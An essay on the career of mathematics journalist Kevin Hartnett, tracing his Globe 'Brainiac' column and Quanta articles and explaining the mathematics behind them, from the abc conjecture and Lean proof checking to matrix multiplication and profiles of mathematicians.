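# Kevin Hartnett: the career of a mathematics journalist

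## From literary essays to a Boston Globe ideas column

Kevin Hartnett is an American journalist who writes about mathematics and computing for general readers. He began as a freelance book reviewer around 2009 and by 2010 was writing essays for The Millions, an online literary magazine. The Boston Globe hired him at the end of 2012, and from 2013 to 2016 he wrote "Brainiac", a column in the paper's Ideas section. He later became senior writer on mathematics and computer science at Quanta Magazine, whose author page now lists him as a contributing writer. His book *The Proof in the Code*, about the proof-checking program Lean, went on sale on 9 June 2026.

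Quanta is an online magazine that covers physics, mathematics, biology and computer science. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of scientific research, pays for it, though Quanta describes itself as editorially independent.

Hartnett's early work gave little sign that he would write about mathematics. In *Letters in the Wind* (2013), an essay for The Millions about learning to write for a living, he recalls spending six days on his first assignment, a 900-word review of Jon Meacham's *American Lion* for The New York Observer. He then spent 20 months assisting the journalist Seth Mnookin on *The Panic Virus*, a book about the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Hartnett transcribed interviews, summarised journal articles and fixed weak transitions in draft chapters. This was probably the closest he came to an apprenticeship in science writing. When the job ended in mid-2010, he went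 back to writing short pieces for alumni magazines and book reviews for The Christian Science Monitor.

### Two essays on *War and Peace*

Hartnett was still working for Mnookin when he read Tolstoy's novel over the winter of 2010 and wrote about it for The Millions. The first post, *Selections from a Winter Reading War and Peace* (2010), is close to a notebook. He was getting through 15 to 20 pages a night, and he copied out favourite passages partly to share them and partly to hold on to the experience a little longer. One real question comes up along the way: do the internet, chain stores and abundance give people today a kind of inner life that nobody had before? Hartnett takes Tolstoy's answer to be no, on the strength of a passage mocking a character who likes to talk about "our days". That is thin support, and he doesn't try to build on it. (The author note under the post mentions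 the Globe column, but somebody must have added it later, since the Globe job was almost three years away.)

In the second, more ambitious essay, which The Millions ran after he had finished reading the novel, Hartnett asks what great art does. He concedes that a lay reader can't easily say what makes the novel great, but argues that such a reader can still recognise greatness, just as a five-year-old can recognise a magnet without the special knowledge needed to explain why it attracts metal. He therefore looks at the novel's effects rather than its construction, and asks how his life would have been different if he had not spent three months reading it.

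Hartnett first describes the social effects. People who saw him with the book told him where they had been when they read it, including a friend who had read it as a Peace Corps volunteer in Colombia. He also found himself retelling scenes, such as Natasha at the opera, which he says he doesn't normally do with novels. He thinks prompting such conversations helps a great book but isn't essential to one.

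The intellectual effects come from Tolstoy's argument that historians had reduced the war of 1812 to a short list of causes, when its outcome depended as much on whether a single soldier charged as on Napoleon's plans. Hartnett applied this idea to the news. Because Tolstoy admired General Kutuzov, who gave up Moscow to save the Russian army, Hartnett guessed that Tolstoy would have backed President Obama's decision to give up the public option in the health care bill.

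He ranks the aesthetic effects highest. He writes that he reads novels for the moment of seeing life distilled into words, and his example is the long account of the Battle of Borodino. Yet when he put the book down that night, he was sitting in the same corner of the couch, outwardly unchanged. His answer to the opening question is that an encounter with greatness fixes a bright point in memory. This isn't quite satisfying, since a car accident does that too, and the essay doesn't distinguish greatness from vividness. But his method of describing the effects of something he couldn't analyze directly suited his next subject very well.

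### "Brainiac"

The column predated Hartnett. Joshua Glenn recalls in *BRAINIAC Q&A (9)* (2012) that he wrote "Brainiac" as a blog for the Ideas section from late 2006 to mid-2008, and that the Globe reused the material in a weekly print column of three items. Glenn's reprints from this and an earlier Globe column give an idea of the form. In one from 2005, he interviews the Harvard landscape scholar John Stilgoe about a new book, in a few hundred words that assume no background.

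Hartnett got the job just before Christmas 2012. In *Letters in the Wind* he calls it a blog and says he wrote ten pieces a week, often on unfamiliar topics. The author note for *The Proof in the Code* describes a weekly column that ran from 2013 to 2016. Both descriptions may well be right, if the paper continued to draw its print column from the blog as it had under Glenn. A writer producing ten pieces a week can't specialise, and needs to grasp other people's ideas quickly and state them fairly.

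He had already written about mathematics for the Globe as a freelancer. The paper published his article *An ABC proof too tough even for mathematicians* (2012) on 3 November 2012. Princeton University Press reprinted it as *An abc Proof Too Tough Even for Mathematicians* (2014) in *The Best Writing on Mathematics 2013*, an annual anthology. The 2016 volume also included his work, according to Nautilus' author page on Hartnett.

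### The abc conjecture and a proof nobody could read

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people believe or suspect is true but have not proved. The abc conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed in 1985, concerns sums a + b = c in which the three whole numbers share no factor except 1. Multiplying together the different primes that divide a, b or c, using each only once, gives a number d. Scientific American's *Contrasts in Number Theory* gives the example 3 + 11 = 14, where the primes are 2, 3, 7 and 11, so d is 462, far more than 14. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is less than 9.

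Sums of the second kind are rare, and the conjecture makes this precise. As the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012) states it in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, for every ε greater than 0, only finitely many such sums have c greater than d^(1+ε). With ε = 0.3, for example, 1 + 8 = 9 is no longer an exception, because 6^1.3 is about 10.3.

Hartnett explains this to newspaper readers by saying that the product of the primes, raised to a power slightly above one, is "almost always" greater than c. "Almost always" replaces "with finitely many exceptions", and little is lost. He gives no numerical example, though two lines of arithmetic would make the abc conjecture much easier to grasp. He does explain why the conjecture matters. The primes that divide a and b ought to have no bearing on the primes that divide their sum, but if the conjecture is true, addition and multiplication constrain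 each other in a way nobody had suspected.

On 30 August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, had posted four papers, 512 pages in all, claiming a proof. Most of Hartnett's article is about why experts couldn't say whether it was right. Before starting on the four papers, a reader had to absorb 750 pages of Mochizuki's earlier work in anabelian geometry, a field that perhaps 50 people in the world knew well enough. The proof also used inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which Mochizuki had invented and he alone practised. He had worked on the problem by himself for nearly 20 years. Established mathematicians had little reason to set aside their own research for the years it would take to read the proof. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture had also been hard, but both grew out of mathematics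 that other people already understood, and experts confirmed them fairly quickly.

Hartnett overstates the link between abc and Wiles's theorem when he reports that any proof of abc would also prove four celebrated theorems, including Wiles's. If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor, then d is at most xyz and so less than z³, while c is zⁿ. Every solution with n of 4 or more is therefore one of the exceptions that abc limits to a finite number. It follows that there are no solutions once n is large enough, but Wiles proved that there are none for any n above 2.

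Hartnett describes how mathematicians were reacting to Mochizuki's argument but doesn't explain the argument itself, which nobody else could have done in November 2012 either. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin had spent two months on it and was intrigued but far from convinced. Vesselin Dimitrov, a graduate student at Yale, and Akshay Venkatesh of Stanford had found an error, which Mochizuki acknowledged and called minor.

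### How mathematicians check a proof

A proof is an argument that derives a statement from accepted assumptions by steps that other mathematicians can check. For example, one can prove that without the ε, when c is compared with d itself, there are infinitely many exceptions. The sums 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, starting with 1 + 8 = 9, are enough. Since 9 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, so does every power of 9, and 9ⁿ − 1 is a multiple of 8. It therefore has 2 as a prime factor at least three times, but d counts that prime only once, so the distinct primes of 9ⁿ − 1 multiply to at most a quarter of it. The only other prime in the sum is 3, from 9ⁿ. Hence d is at most three quarters of 9ⁿ − 1, which is less than c. This holds for every n, which no list of examples could show, however long. A patient reader can check the argument in a few minutes without trusting anybody.

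Nobody can do the same with 512 pages in a new language, so mathematicians check long proofs as a community. Kevin Knudson (2015) describes the usual process in *A purported new mathematics proof is impenetrable*. A journal editor sends the paper to an expert, who scans it for a significant new idea. A paper without one gets little further attention. Otherwise, the expert checks it carefully, other experts may join in, and the community may eventually agree that the conjecture has become a theorem.

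Mathematicians disagreed about who should start this process for abc. Eleven days after the Globe article, O'Neil wrote that an argument that convinces only its author isn't a proof, and that Mochizuki had a duty to convince others. Minhyong Kim of Oxford told Hartnett that many sceptics were reacting to something they couldn't follow. Both may be right, but O'Neil's point matters more to the status of the theorem. Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word* reached the same view six months after the papers appeared, and named the Globe among the outlets that had trumpeted the claim. That is a little hard on Hartnett, who had written that the work might be a "colossal blind alley".

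The agreement never came. Dimitrov later told Scientific American, for *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*, that the overall strategy remained "totally elusive". In September 2018 Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt reported what Stix called a "serious, unfixable gap", as another writer recounted in Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018). Mochizuki denied that there was a gap, and in 2021 a journal of his own institute published the papers, but this did not settle the dispute. Kirti Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, faults both sides. Mochizuki's argument requires many distinct versions of a certain mathematical structure. Joshi argues that Mochizuki never properly showed that there is more than one, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that there can't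 be.

### What a proof assistant does instead

Computers can also check proofs. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because this takes so many steps, people write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, which checks them. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, starts the history with Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath in 1967. Lean, which Leo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is now the proof assistant most widely used by mathematicians.

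To put the argument about 9ⁿ into Lean, a person would type the claim in Lean's language and then justify every step, including ones that nobody bothers to write on paper, such as that 9ⁿ − 1 and 9ⁿ share no factor. Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems formalized in Lean, supplies many of these small facts. A small core program, the kernel, then checks each inference against the rules and rejects the proof if any fails. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians rely heavily on authors they know and journals they trust because no one can personally verify every result they use, and this kind of checking reduces that reliance.

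People still have to read the specification, the exact statement that the proof is supposed to establish. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a wrong specification. Two lines of Lean state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. It would reject any attempted proof, but only a human reader would notice that the statement isn't Fermat's theorem.

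Mathematicians are now using formalization to examine the abc dispute. On 31 March 2026, researchers in Japan, the Netherlands and Canada launched Project LANA to formalize anabelian geometry and verify Mochizuki's theory, according to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026). Mochizuki is also working on formalization, and his progress report *Formalization of IUT* (2026) relays a Lean expert's advice to begin with the basic definitions. The work is slow, and it raises again the difficulty Hartnett described in 2012, because anyone translating an argument into Lean has to understand it first. By July the LANA team had neither confirmed nor excluded a gap in the proof. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* leaves open whether the obstacle lies in the proof or in the team's understanding of it. In August Spektrum's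 *Eine neue Geometrie* still described the field as divided, with some mathematicians trying to keep the dispute from overshadowing anabelian geometry. Hartnett had worried in 2012 that the rest of Mochizuki's work would go unread if the proof failed.

The process is very different when a proof is written in Lean from the start. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the next day he had compiled all of it, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and checked them with a second, independently written kernel without errors. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer.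 Rubinstein's 265-page guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

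## Staff years at Quanta Magazine and the subjects covered

Hartnett started writing for Quanta while he still had the Globe column. His earliest piece there, from 13 January 2015, is about the triangulation conjecture, the disproved claim that every space can be divided into small simple units. Quanta lists seven items for that year, on rather scattered subjects. Two are on biology, one about a technique that raised the number of known bacteria by almost 50 percent and the other an interview with Christoph Adami, who studies the origin of life as a problem about information. Another is on cryptography. In December he returned to the abc conjecture with a report on a conference about Mochizuki's proof, where, according to Quanta's summary, "optimism mixed with bafflement".

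By early December 2026 Quanta Magazine's author pages for Hartnett ran to 159 items, nine to a page:

| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The total includes interviews, a video and an interactive map of mathematics as well as ordinary articles. One of the four items for 2026 has no date. He published two thirds of the items from 2017 to 2020, at a rate of about one every two weeks.

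Sorting Hartnett's articles by subject takes some guesswork, because a typical Quanta article is about a result that connects two fields. Sorted by headline and summary, with one subject each, the 52 items from 2020 to 2023 include ten on topology and geometry, seven on graph theory and other combinatorics (the mathematics of finite arrangements), six on mathematical physics, six on computers that do mathematics, five on number theory, three on algorithms and two on quantum computing. The remaining 13 are mostly profiles and general explainers, plus a few on other topics, such as herd immunity. Quantum computing had a larger share a little earlier, with four articles between April and July 2019.

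Some of this work also appeared in *The Prime Number Conspiracy*, an anthology of Quanta's mathematics writing. Penguin lists Hartnett among eight contributors to the book.

### The working method

Hartnett isn't a mathematician. He told Publishers Weekly, in an interview about *The Proof in the Code*, that he learns the material alongside his readers, and that the hardest part is "forming my own correct conceptual understanding" of it, which can take weeks. Once he sees how the pieces fit together at the right level of detail, he finds them fairly straightforward to explain. Moving to Quanta gave him some of the time he needed, because his output fell from ten pieces a week at "Brainiac" to about one item a fortnight. Even at that pace, he must have either worked on several at once or understood most of them much faster.

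In June 2020 Hartnett reported that Joshua Greene and Andrew Lobb had proved a version of the "rectangular peg problem": every smooth closed curve passes through the corners of a rectangle of any given proportions. The older question of whether every closed curve, even a very jagged one, passes through the corners of a square was still open. In *Linkage* (2020), on his blog 11011110, the computer scientist David Eppstein complained about Quanta's oversimplifications and wrote that Wikipedia editors had to fend off repeated edits by readers whom the article had misled. His complaint about the article's effect on readers is fair, although Quanta's summary did specify "a version" of the problem.

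### Matrix multiplication and the hope of exponent two

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the results. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications, so the school method needs n³ multiplications, or eight for 2-by-2 matrices and 64 for 4-by-4. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that the best possible methods can approach as n grows. It can't be less than 2, because writing down the answer takes n² steps.

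In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), Hartnett tells how Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. Hartnett doesn't give Strassen's formulas, but one of them shows the trick. Let the top row of the first matrix be a, b and the right-hand column of the second be f, h. The school method computes the top-right entry of the product as af + bh. Strassen computes it as a(f − h) + (a + b)h, which has the same value and also takes two multiplications. But he can reuse both products in other entries, which saves one multiplication overall.

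Hartnett explains why such a small saving matters. The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so one can split an 8-by-8 matrix into four 4-by-4 blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and repeat the process inside each block. Each time the matrix size n doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of seven instead of eight. Multiplying two 8-by-8 matrices therefore takes 343 multiplications instead of 512, and the general count is n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

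His explanation of why additions don't matter is wrong, though. He writes that the number of additions equals the number of entries, so 16 for 4-by-4 matrices, but the school method needs three additions per entry, or 48 in total. The real reason is that adding two blocks takes one step per entry, whereas multiplying them requires repeating the whole procedure. The 14 extra additions in Strassen's method therefore slow it by a constant factor but don't change the exponent.

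The article reported a bound of 2.3728596 by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. It improved on the 2014 record by about four millionths, which Hartnett rounds up to a hundred-thousandth. Like its predecessors, it used the laser method, in which researchers find a fast way to solve a different problem, about three-dimensional arrays called tensors, and then work out how much matrix multiplication they can extract from it. Hartnett aptly compares this to an exchange rate. He is less careful about the history. He writes that Strassen later gave the name "laser method" to the approach Arnold Schönhage used in 1981, but according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), Strassen introduced the method himself in 1986.

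Chris Umans of Caltech told Hartnett that this family of methods was unlikely to reach exponent two. Researchers kept refining the methods and lowered the upper bound on the exponent, ω, to 2.371866 and then to 2.371552 by January 2024. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues reached 2.371177 with the help of an AI system from Google DeepMind (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This lowered the bound by 0.12, compared with 0.0017 for all the improvements from 2012 to August 2026 combined.

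OpenAI's proof starts from polynomials, expressions such as 2 + 3z + z². Multiplying them takes little computation. If one polynomial has *a* coefficients and the other has *b*, their product has *a* + *b* − 1, which one can recover by evaluating both polynomials at *a* + *b* − 1 points and multiplying the values. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues proved the general version somewhat differently in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026).

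The saving is easiest to see in the explicit algorithm that Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, built from OpenAI's idea. Suppose we need to multiply a polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Pass instead multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. He then shifts each result one power of z further than the last and adds them all up. The middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ in the low powers of z and the last product, with a minus sign, in the high ones. He can read off AP₁ and work out the other products one after another. If c is large enough, he also uses the empty powers between the two ends to carry part of one more product.

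So c multiplications yield c + 2 results, a gain of 1 + 2/c. The price is that the polynomials get longer, by a factor of 1 + 3/c in Pass's main example. By repeating the step in many variables and turning the result into a method for matrices, he gets any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and 3/2 × 3/2 is 9/4. Nobody will run this algorithm, which Pass calls "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

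Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of these particular ingredients gives anything better than 9/4, but left open whether other ingredients might. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page paper arguing that none can, because ω is exactly 9/4. A computer has checked part of the proof, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If the rest is also right, the "mythic goal" in Hartnett's headline is impossible to reach. His article holds up well either way, because it reported both opinions. Umans wanted the exponent to be two "because it's beautiful", while Strassen said no five times in a row when Vassilevska Williams asked him whether it could be.

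### Freedman's proof: accepted and nearly lost

Hartnett also wrote about a theorem that was in trouble even though nobody disputed it. *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof*, published in Quanta Magazine on 9 September 2021, is about Michael Freedman's 1981 proof of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a finite four-dimensional space with no edges, and none of the holes topologists can detect, must match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere point for point, continuously in both directions.

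Stephen Smale had already proved the corresponding statement in five or more dimensions. The standard technique in those dimensions simplifies a space by sliding one surface off another across a disc. A disc is two-dimensional, and since 2 + 2 is less than 5, a small nudge can stop it crossing itself. In four dimensions, the disc generally still crosses itself at isolated points. Andrew Casson proposed repairing each crossing with another disc, then repairing that disc's own crossings in the same way, and so on forever. Freedman proved that the resulting infinite tower of discs is continuously equivalent to an ordinary thickened disc, so the technique works in four dimensions too.

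Experts accepted Freedman's proof largely because he explained it to them in person. His published paper left out a great deal, and most of the people who could fill the gaps had learned how from him or from each other. Topologists kept using the theorem for decades while the number who could reconstruct the proof shrank. Almost the reverse happened to Mochizuki, who had written 512 pages and convinced very few people. The book *The Disc Embedding Theorem*, whose five editors include Mark Powell and Arunima Ray, is an attempt to write out the argument fully enough for a reader to learn it without knowing anyone in the group.

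Because the tower is infinite, Freedman's argument gives a continuous match with the sphere but not necessarily a smooth one, free of creases. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an OpenAI model constructed spaces that have no smooth match, which settled the separate question of whether one always exists and left Freedman's theorem unaffected.

### Early reports on computers that do mathematics

Hartnett was interested in machine-checked reasoning well before he wrote about Lean. In May 2015 he described Vladimir Voevodsky's attempt to put mathematics on new foundations that a computer could check, and in September 2016 he wrote about programmers who prove that software meets its specification. He also interviewed Judea Pearl about AI for Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), in which Pearl argued that the field had been in a rut for decades.

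Hartnett then wrote three pieces, published in a little over ten months, that look much more important now than they could have at the time. Quanta Magazine published *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* on 21 September 2020. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six hard problems worth seven points each, and computer scientists wanted to build an AI system that could win a gold medal. The organisers of this "Grand Challenge", who included Lean's creator Leo de Moura, planned to give the system the problems in Lean and have it write its proofs in Lean too, so that no human would have to grade them.

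This still looked a long way off in February 2023, when Quanta Magazine introduced another Hartnett article with the remark that large language models "still struggle with basic reasoning tasks". In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, with AlphaProof writing its proofs in Lean. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. The researchers Hartnett wrote about were right that a machine could do it, but the first models to succeed didn't need the formal language that the challenge was built around. They worked from the ordinary text of the problems and wrote their answers in ordinary prose, so people had to grade them.

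*Building the Mathematical Library of the Future*, about Lean's shared library, Mathlib, appeared ten days after the Olympiad piece. Quanta's summary describes Mathlib's builders as "a small community" who hoped it was the future of their field. By 2025 the library had more than 200,000 theorems. It was a difficult subject for a journalist because there was no single breakthrough to report, and most of what its builders were adding was mathematics that undergraduates already knew.

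Quanta Magazine ran *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* on 28 July 2021, after mathematicians had used Lean to verify a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, who had earlier found a gap in Mochizuki's proof. Scholze and Dustin Clausen had been developing condensed mathematics, a way to make the methods of algebra work on spaces where distance and continuity matter. They needed the theorem to bring the real numbers into this framework. Scholze thought it might be his most important result, but he wasn't completely sure of the proof and suspected that few people had read it closely. In December 2020 he publicly challenged the Lean community to check it.

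By the end of May 2021, a group led by Johan Commelin had verified the part of the proof that worried Scholze most, and Hartnett reported this success. The group finished verifying the whole theorem in July 2022. Scholze's theorem, like Freedman's, which Hartnett wrote about six weeks after that report, rested on an argument that hardly anyone had mastered. Freedman's successors wrote a book that teaches the proof, but its readers still have to notice any mistakes themselves. Commelin's group produced a file that a computer can recheck at any time, though a person who reads it won't necessarily understand why the theorem is true. Scholze said that the work had nevertheless taught him what made his proof succeed.

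### When the staff post ended

No available source gives the date Hartnett left the staff. He published 24 items in 2020, 14 in 2021 and five in 2022, with only one piece between 26 October 2021 and mid-June 2022. He may well have left around the start of 2022, but a period of leave or a long project would have produced the same pattern.

His Quanta bylines don't show which title he held at the time, because the magazine now labels his old work with his present one. Even a piece from 13 February 2020, in the middle of his busiest years, appears under "Contributing Writer". Nautilus, which republished many of his articles, still lists him as a senior writer in a note beside one from January 2023. The note also says he writes "Brainiac", which ended in 2016, so it was already years out of date. If it was accurate when written, he had the Quanta title by 2016. Writing the book doesn't explain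 the drop in 2022 either, because he told Publishers Weekly that he had started it two years before the interview, which probably means 2024.

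## The mathematicians Hartnett profiled

Few people appear more than once in Hartnett's work, probably because he mostly covered new results, which usually come from new people. At least six mathematicians do recur, if we count the Globe article on the abc conjecture, which included three of them. Hartnett returned to Mochizuki's proof in 2015. Vesselin Dimitrov, the graduate student who had helped find an error in it, was the subject of a May 2020 Quanta Magazine article on his proof of a conjecture about polynomials. Minhyong Kim, whom Hartnett had quoted on Mochizuki's critics, comes closest to being a regular subject. In May 2023 Hartnett interviewed him about Mathematics for Humanity, an initiative Kim leads to get mathematicians working on social problems. Kim is probably also the unnamed "eminent mathematician" who, according to Quanta Magazine's summary of a December 2017 article,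 took ideas for number theory from physics.

The other three are Vladimir Voevodsky, Terence Tao and Peter Scholze. Hartnett wrote Voevodsky's obituary in 2017, and Tao appears in articles from 2019 and 2026. Hartnett's two articles about Scholze came out nine days apart in July 2021. One was about his work with Laurent Fargues on number theory and geometry, and the other was about the theorem checked in Lean. Hartnett wrote only one article about Lauren Williams.

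Hartnett therefore usually had only one article to introduce a mathematician. He tends to start a profile with a puzzle about the person and use the mathematics to help answer it.

### June Huh and Caucher Birkar

June Huh went far in mathematics despite starting late. In *A Path Less Taken to the Peak of the Math World* (Quanta Magazine, 2017), Hartnett writes that a bad test at elementary school convinced Huh he was no good at mathematics. He wrote poetry as a teenager and then planned to become a science journalist. In his last year at university, he attended lectures by Heisuke Hironaka, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Huh hoped Hironaka would be his first subject as a journalist. They began having lunch together, and over about three years Hironaka taught him singularity theory, the study of points where a shape is not smooth. Huh hid how little he understood.

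Huh's first big result is about colouring graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. Suppose we have q colours for the corners of a triangle, and joined corners must differ. There are q choices for the first corner, q − 1 for the second and q − 2 for the third, so the number of colourings is q³ − 3q² + 2q. Ignoring signs, the coefficients are 1, 3 and 2, and the square of the middle one, 9, is more than the product of its neighbours, 2. A sequence is called log-concave if the square of every number between two others is at least the product of its neighbours. Read's conjecture is that the coefficients are log-concave for every graph.

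To count the colourings of a rectangle, one can delete an edge, which leaves q(q − 1)³ colourings, and subtract those in which the two separated corners match. These correspond to the colourings of a triangle. The answer is q⁴ − 4q³ + 6q² − 3q, and 1, 4, 6, 3 is log-concave too. Hartnett goes through this step (Quanta had to correct his polynomial) because it shows why the pattern is surprising. Adding or subtracting log-concave sequences usually gives one that isn't log-concave. For example, 1, 3, 8 and 8, 3, 1 are both log-concave, but their sum, 9, 6, 9, is not. Huh explained the pattern by building a singularity from a graph, and learned only afterwards that he had proved a known conjecture.

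Rota's conjecture is the same claim about matroids, which record which members of a finite collection are independent of one another. Huh and Eric Katz proved it for matroids that come from actual vectors, but were stuck on the rest for years. They knew a version of the Hodge index theorem would be enough. In that theorem, for suitable curves on a surface, the square of the number of times two curves cross is at least as large as the product of their "self-crossing" numbers, which is the log-concave rule again. Hartnett leaves out this explanation, so his readers have to take the connection on trust. Karim Adiprasito saw how to prove the theorem for matroids as part of a larger package of statements, and the three posted a full proof in November 2015.

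Hartnett argues that Huh succeeded partly because of his odd start. This is plausible, since few people working on graphs would have known Hironaka's singularity theory. But he exaggerates when he compares Huh to someone who first picks up a tennis racket at 18 and wins Wimbledon at 20. Huh had studied physics and astronomy, had years of close tuition from a Fields medallist, and was 32 when the Rota proof appeared.

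Caucher Birkar grew up on a subsistence farm in Kurdish Iran during the war with Iraq, and sought asylum in England in the final year of his degree. Hartnett profiled him in Quanta Magazine's *An Innovator Who Brings Order to an Infinitude of Equations* (2018), when he won a Fields Medal. The profile centres on Birkar's wish to create something new, which goes back to his school days, when he wrote proofs of results that turned out to be already known.

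Birkar classifies algebraic varieties, the shapes formed by the solutions of polynomial equations. Those with positive curvature are called Fano varieties. In 2016 he proved that the Fano varieties of any given dimension, if their singularities are mild enough, form a family that finitely many parameters can describe. The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2018* lists this result first in his citation. Hartnett illustrates what a parameter does very well by comparing the varieties to the lines through a point in a plane. There are infinitely many lines, but each can be identified by where it crosses a circle.

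He is less accurate about the wider theory. He writes that mathematicians hope to reduce every variety to one of three types, with positive, zero or negative curvature, but they actually hope to build every variety out of the three types, because some varieties are mixtures. For example, attaching a sphere to every point of a two-holed doughnut gives a variety that curves positively along the spheres and negatively in the other direction, and none of the permitted changes removes the mixture.

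Hartnett doesn't connect Birkar's life to his mathematics very well in this profile. He moves from one to the other by remarking that algebraic geometry is a blending of cultures too. Birkar's meeting with Vyacheslav Shokurov at a conference in 2002 explains more. Shokurov was one of the few people still working on this kind of classification after most had given up, and he drew Birkar into it.

### Lauren Williams and the positive Grassmannian

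Hartnett's profile of Williams, *A Mathematician’s Unanticipated Journey Through the Physical World* (Quanta Magazine, December 2020), connects her personality to her work much better. He asks how a single shape led her to water waves and particle physics. Part of the answer is that she dislikes competing. She told him she would rather not work on what everybody else is working on, and this left her free to follow odd leads.

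A Grassmannian is a shape that catalogues simpler shapes. One example catalogues all the straight lines through the centre of a sphere. Each line crosses the surface at two opposite points, so half the sphere is enough to list them. Three numbers, such as 1, 2, 3, give a line's direction. The positive Grassmannian contains only the lines whose three numbers can all be positive or zero, and these fill a curved triangle that covers a quarter of the half-sphere. Sorting these lines by which numbers are zero gives seven "cells": the triangle's three corners, three sides and interior.

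Hartnett's example is almost too easy, because every pattern except three zeros occurs. Planes in four-dimensional space show why counting the cells was worth a theorem. Two rows of four numbers describe such a plane, and each pair of columns has a determinant, ad − bc, where a and b are the numbers in one column and c and d those in the other. Writing p₁₂ for the determinant of columns 1 and 2, and so on, the six determinants always satisfy

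p₁₃p₂₄ = p₁₂p₃₄ + p₁₄p₂₃.

If none is negative and p₁₃ is zero, then both products on the right must also be zero. Constraints like this leave only 33 of the 63 conceivable patterns. In 2003, Williams found a formula that counts the cells for a positive Grassmannian of any size.

In 2009 Williams noticed that Yuji Kodama, a physicist at Ohio State University, had cited her work in a study of shallow water waves. She couldn't follow his paper, so she invited him to Berkeley, where she had trouble following him in person too. Then he drew two merging waves as two lines that meet and continue as one. Williams already used diagrams like this to describe points of the positive Grassmannian. Earlier work had matched each point to a wave pattern, and she and Kodama went on to prove that the point's cell determines the pattern's large-scale form. Their meeting is probably the best scene in any of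 the profiles, because a reader can see Williams recognise the diagram and understand what she recognised.

Her later work uses the cells as tiles to measure the amplituhedron, a shape whose volume physicists use to calculate how likely a particle collision is to turn out a given way. Hartnett notes that she had proved this only for simpler versions. He wrote about the amplituhedron again in October 2025, in an article on its links to origami. Williams won a MacArthur Fellowship the same month. Cambridge Day (2025) reports that her mathematics also turns up in traffic flow.

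### Hannah Cairo's counterexample

Hannah Cairo was 17 when she posted her disproof of the Mizohata-Takeuchi conjecture in February 2025. The conjecture is about waves whose frequencies all lie on a curved surface such as a sphere. It would limit the wave's energy inside any region of space to a constant, times the strength of the wave, times the greatest length that any straight line covers inside the region. A wave could then be strong throughout a large, scattered region only if some line ran through a lot of it.

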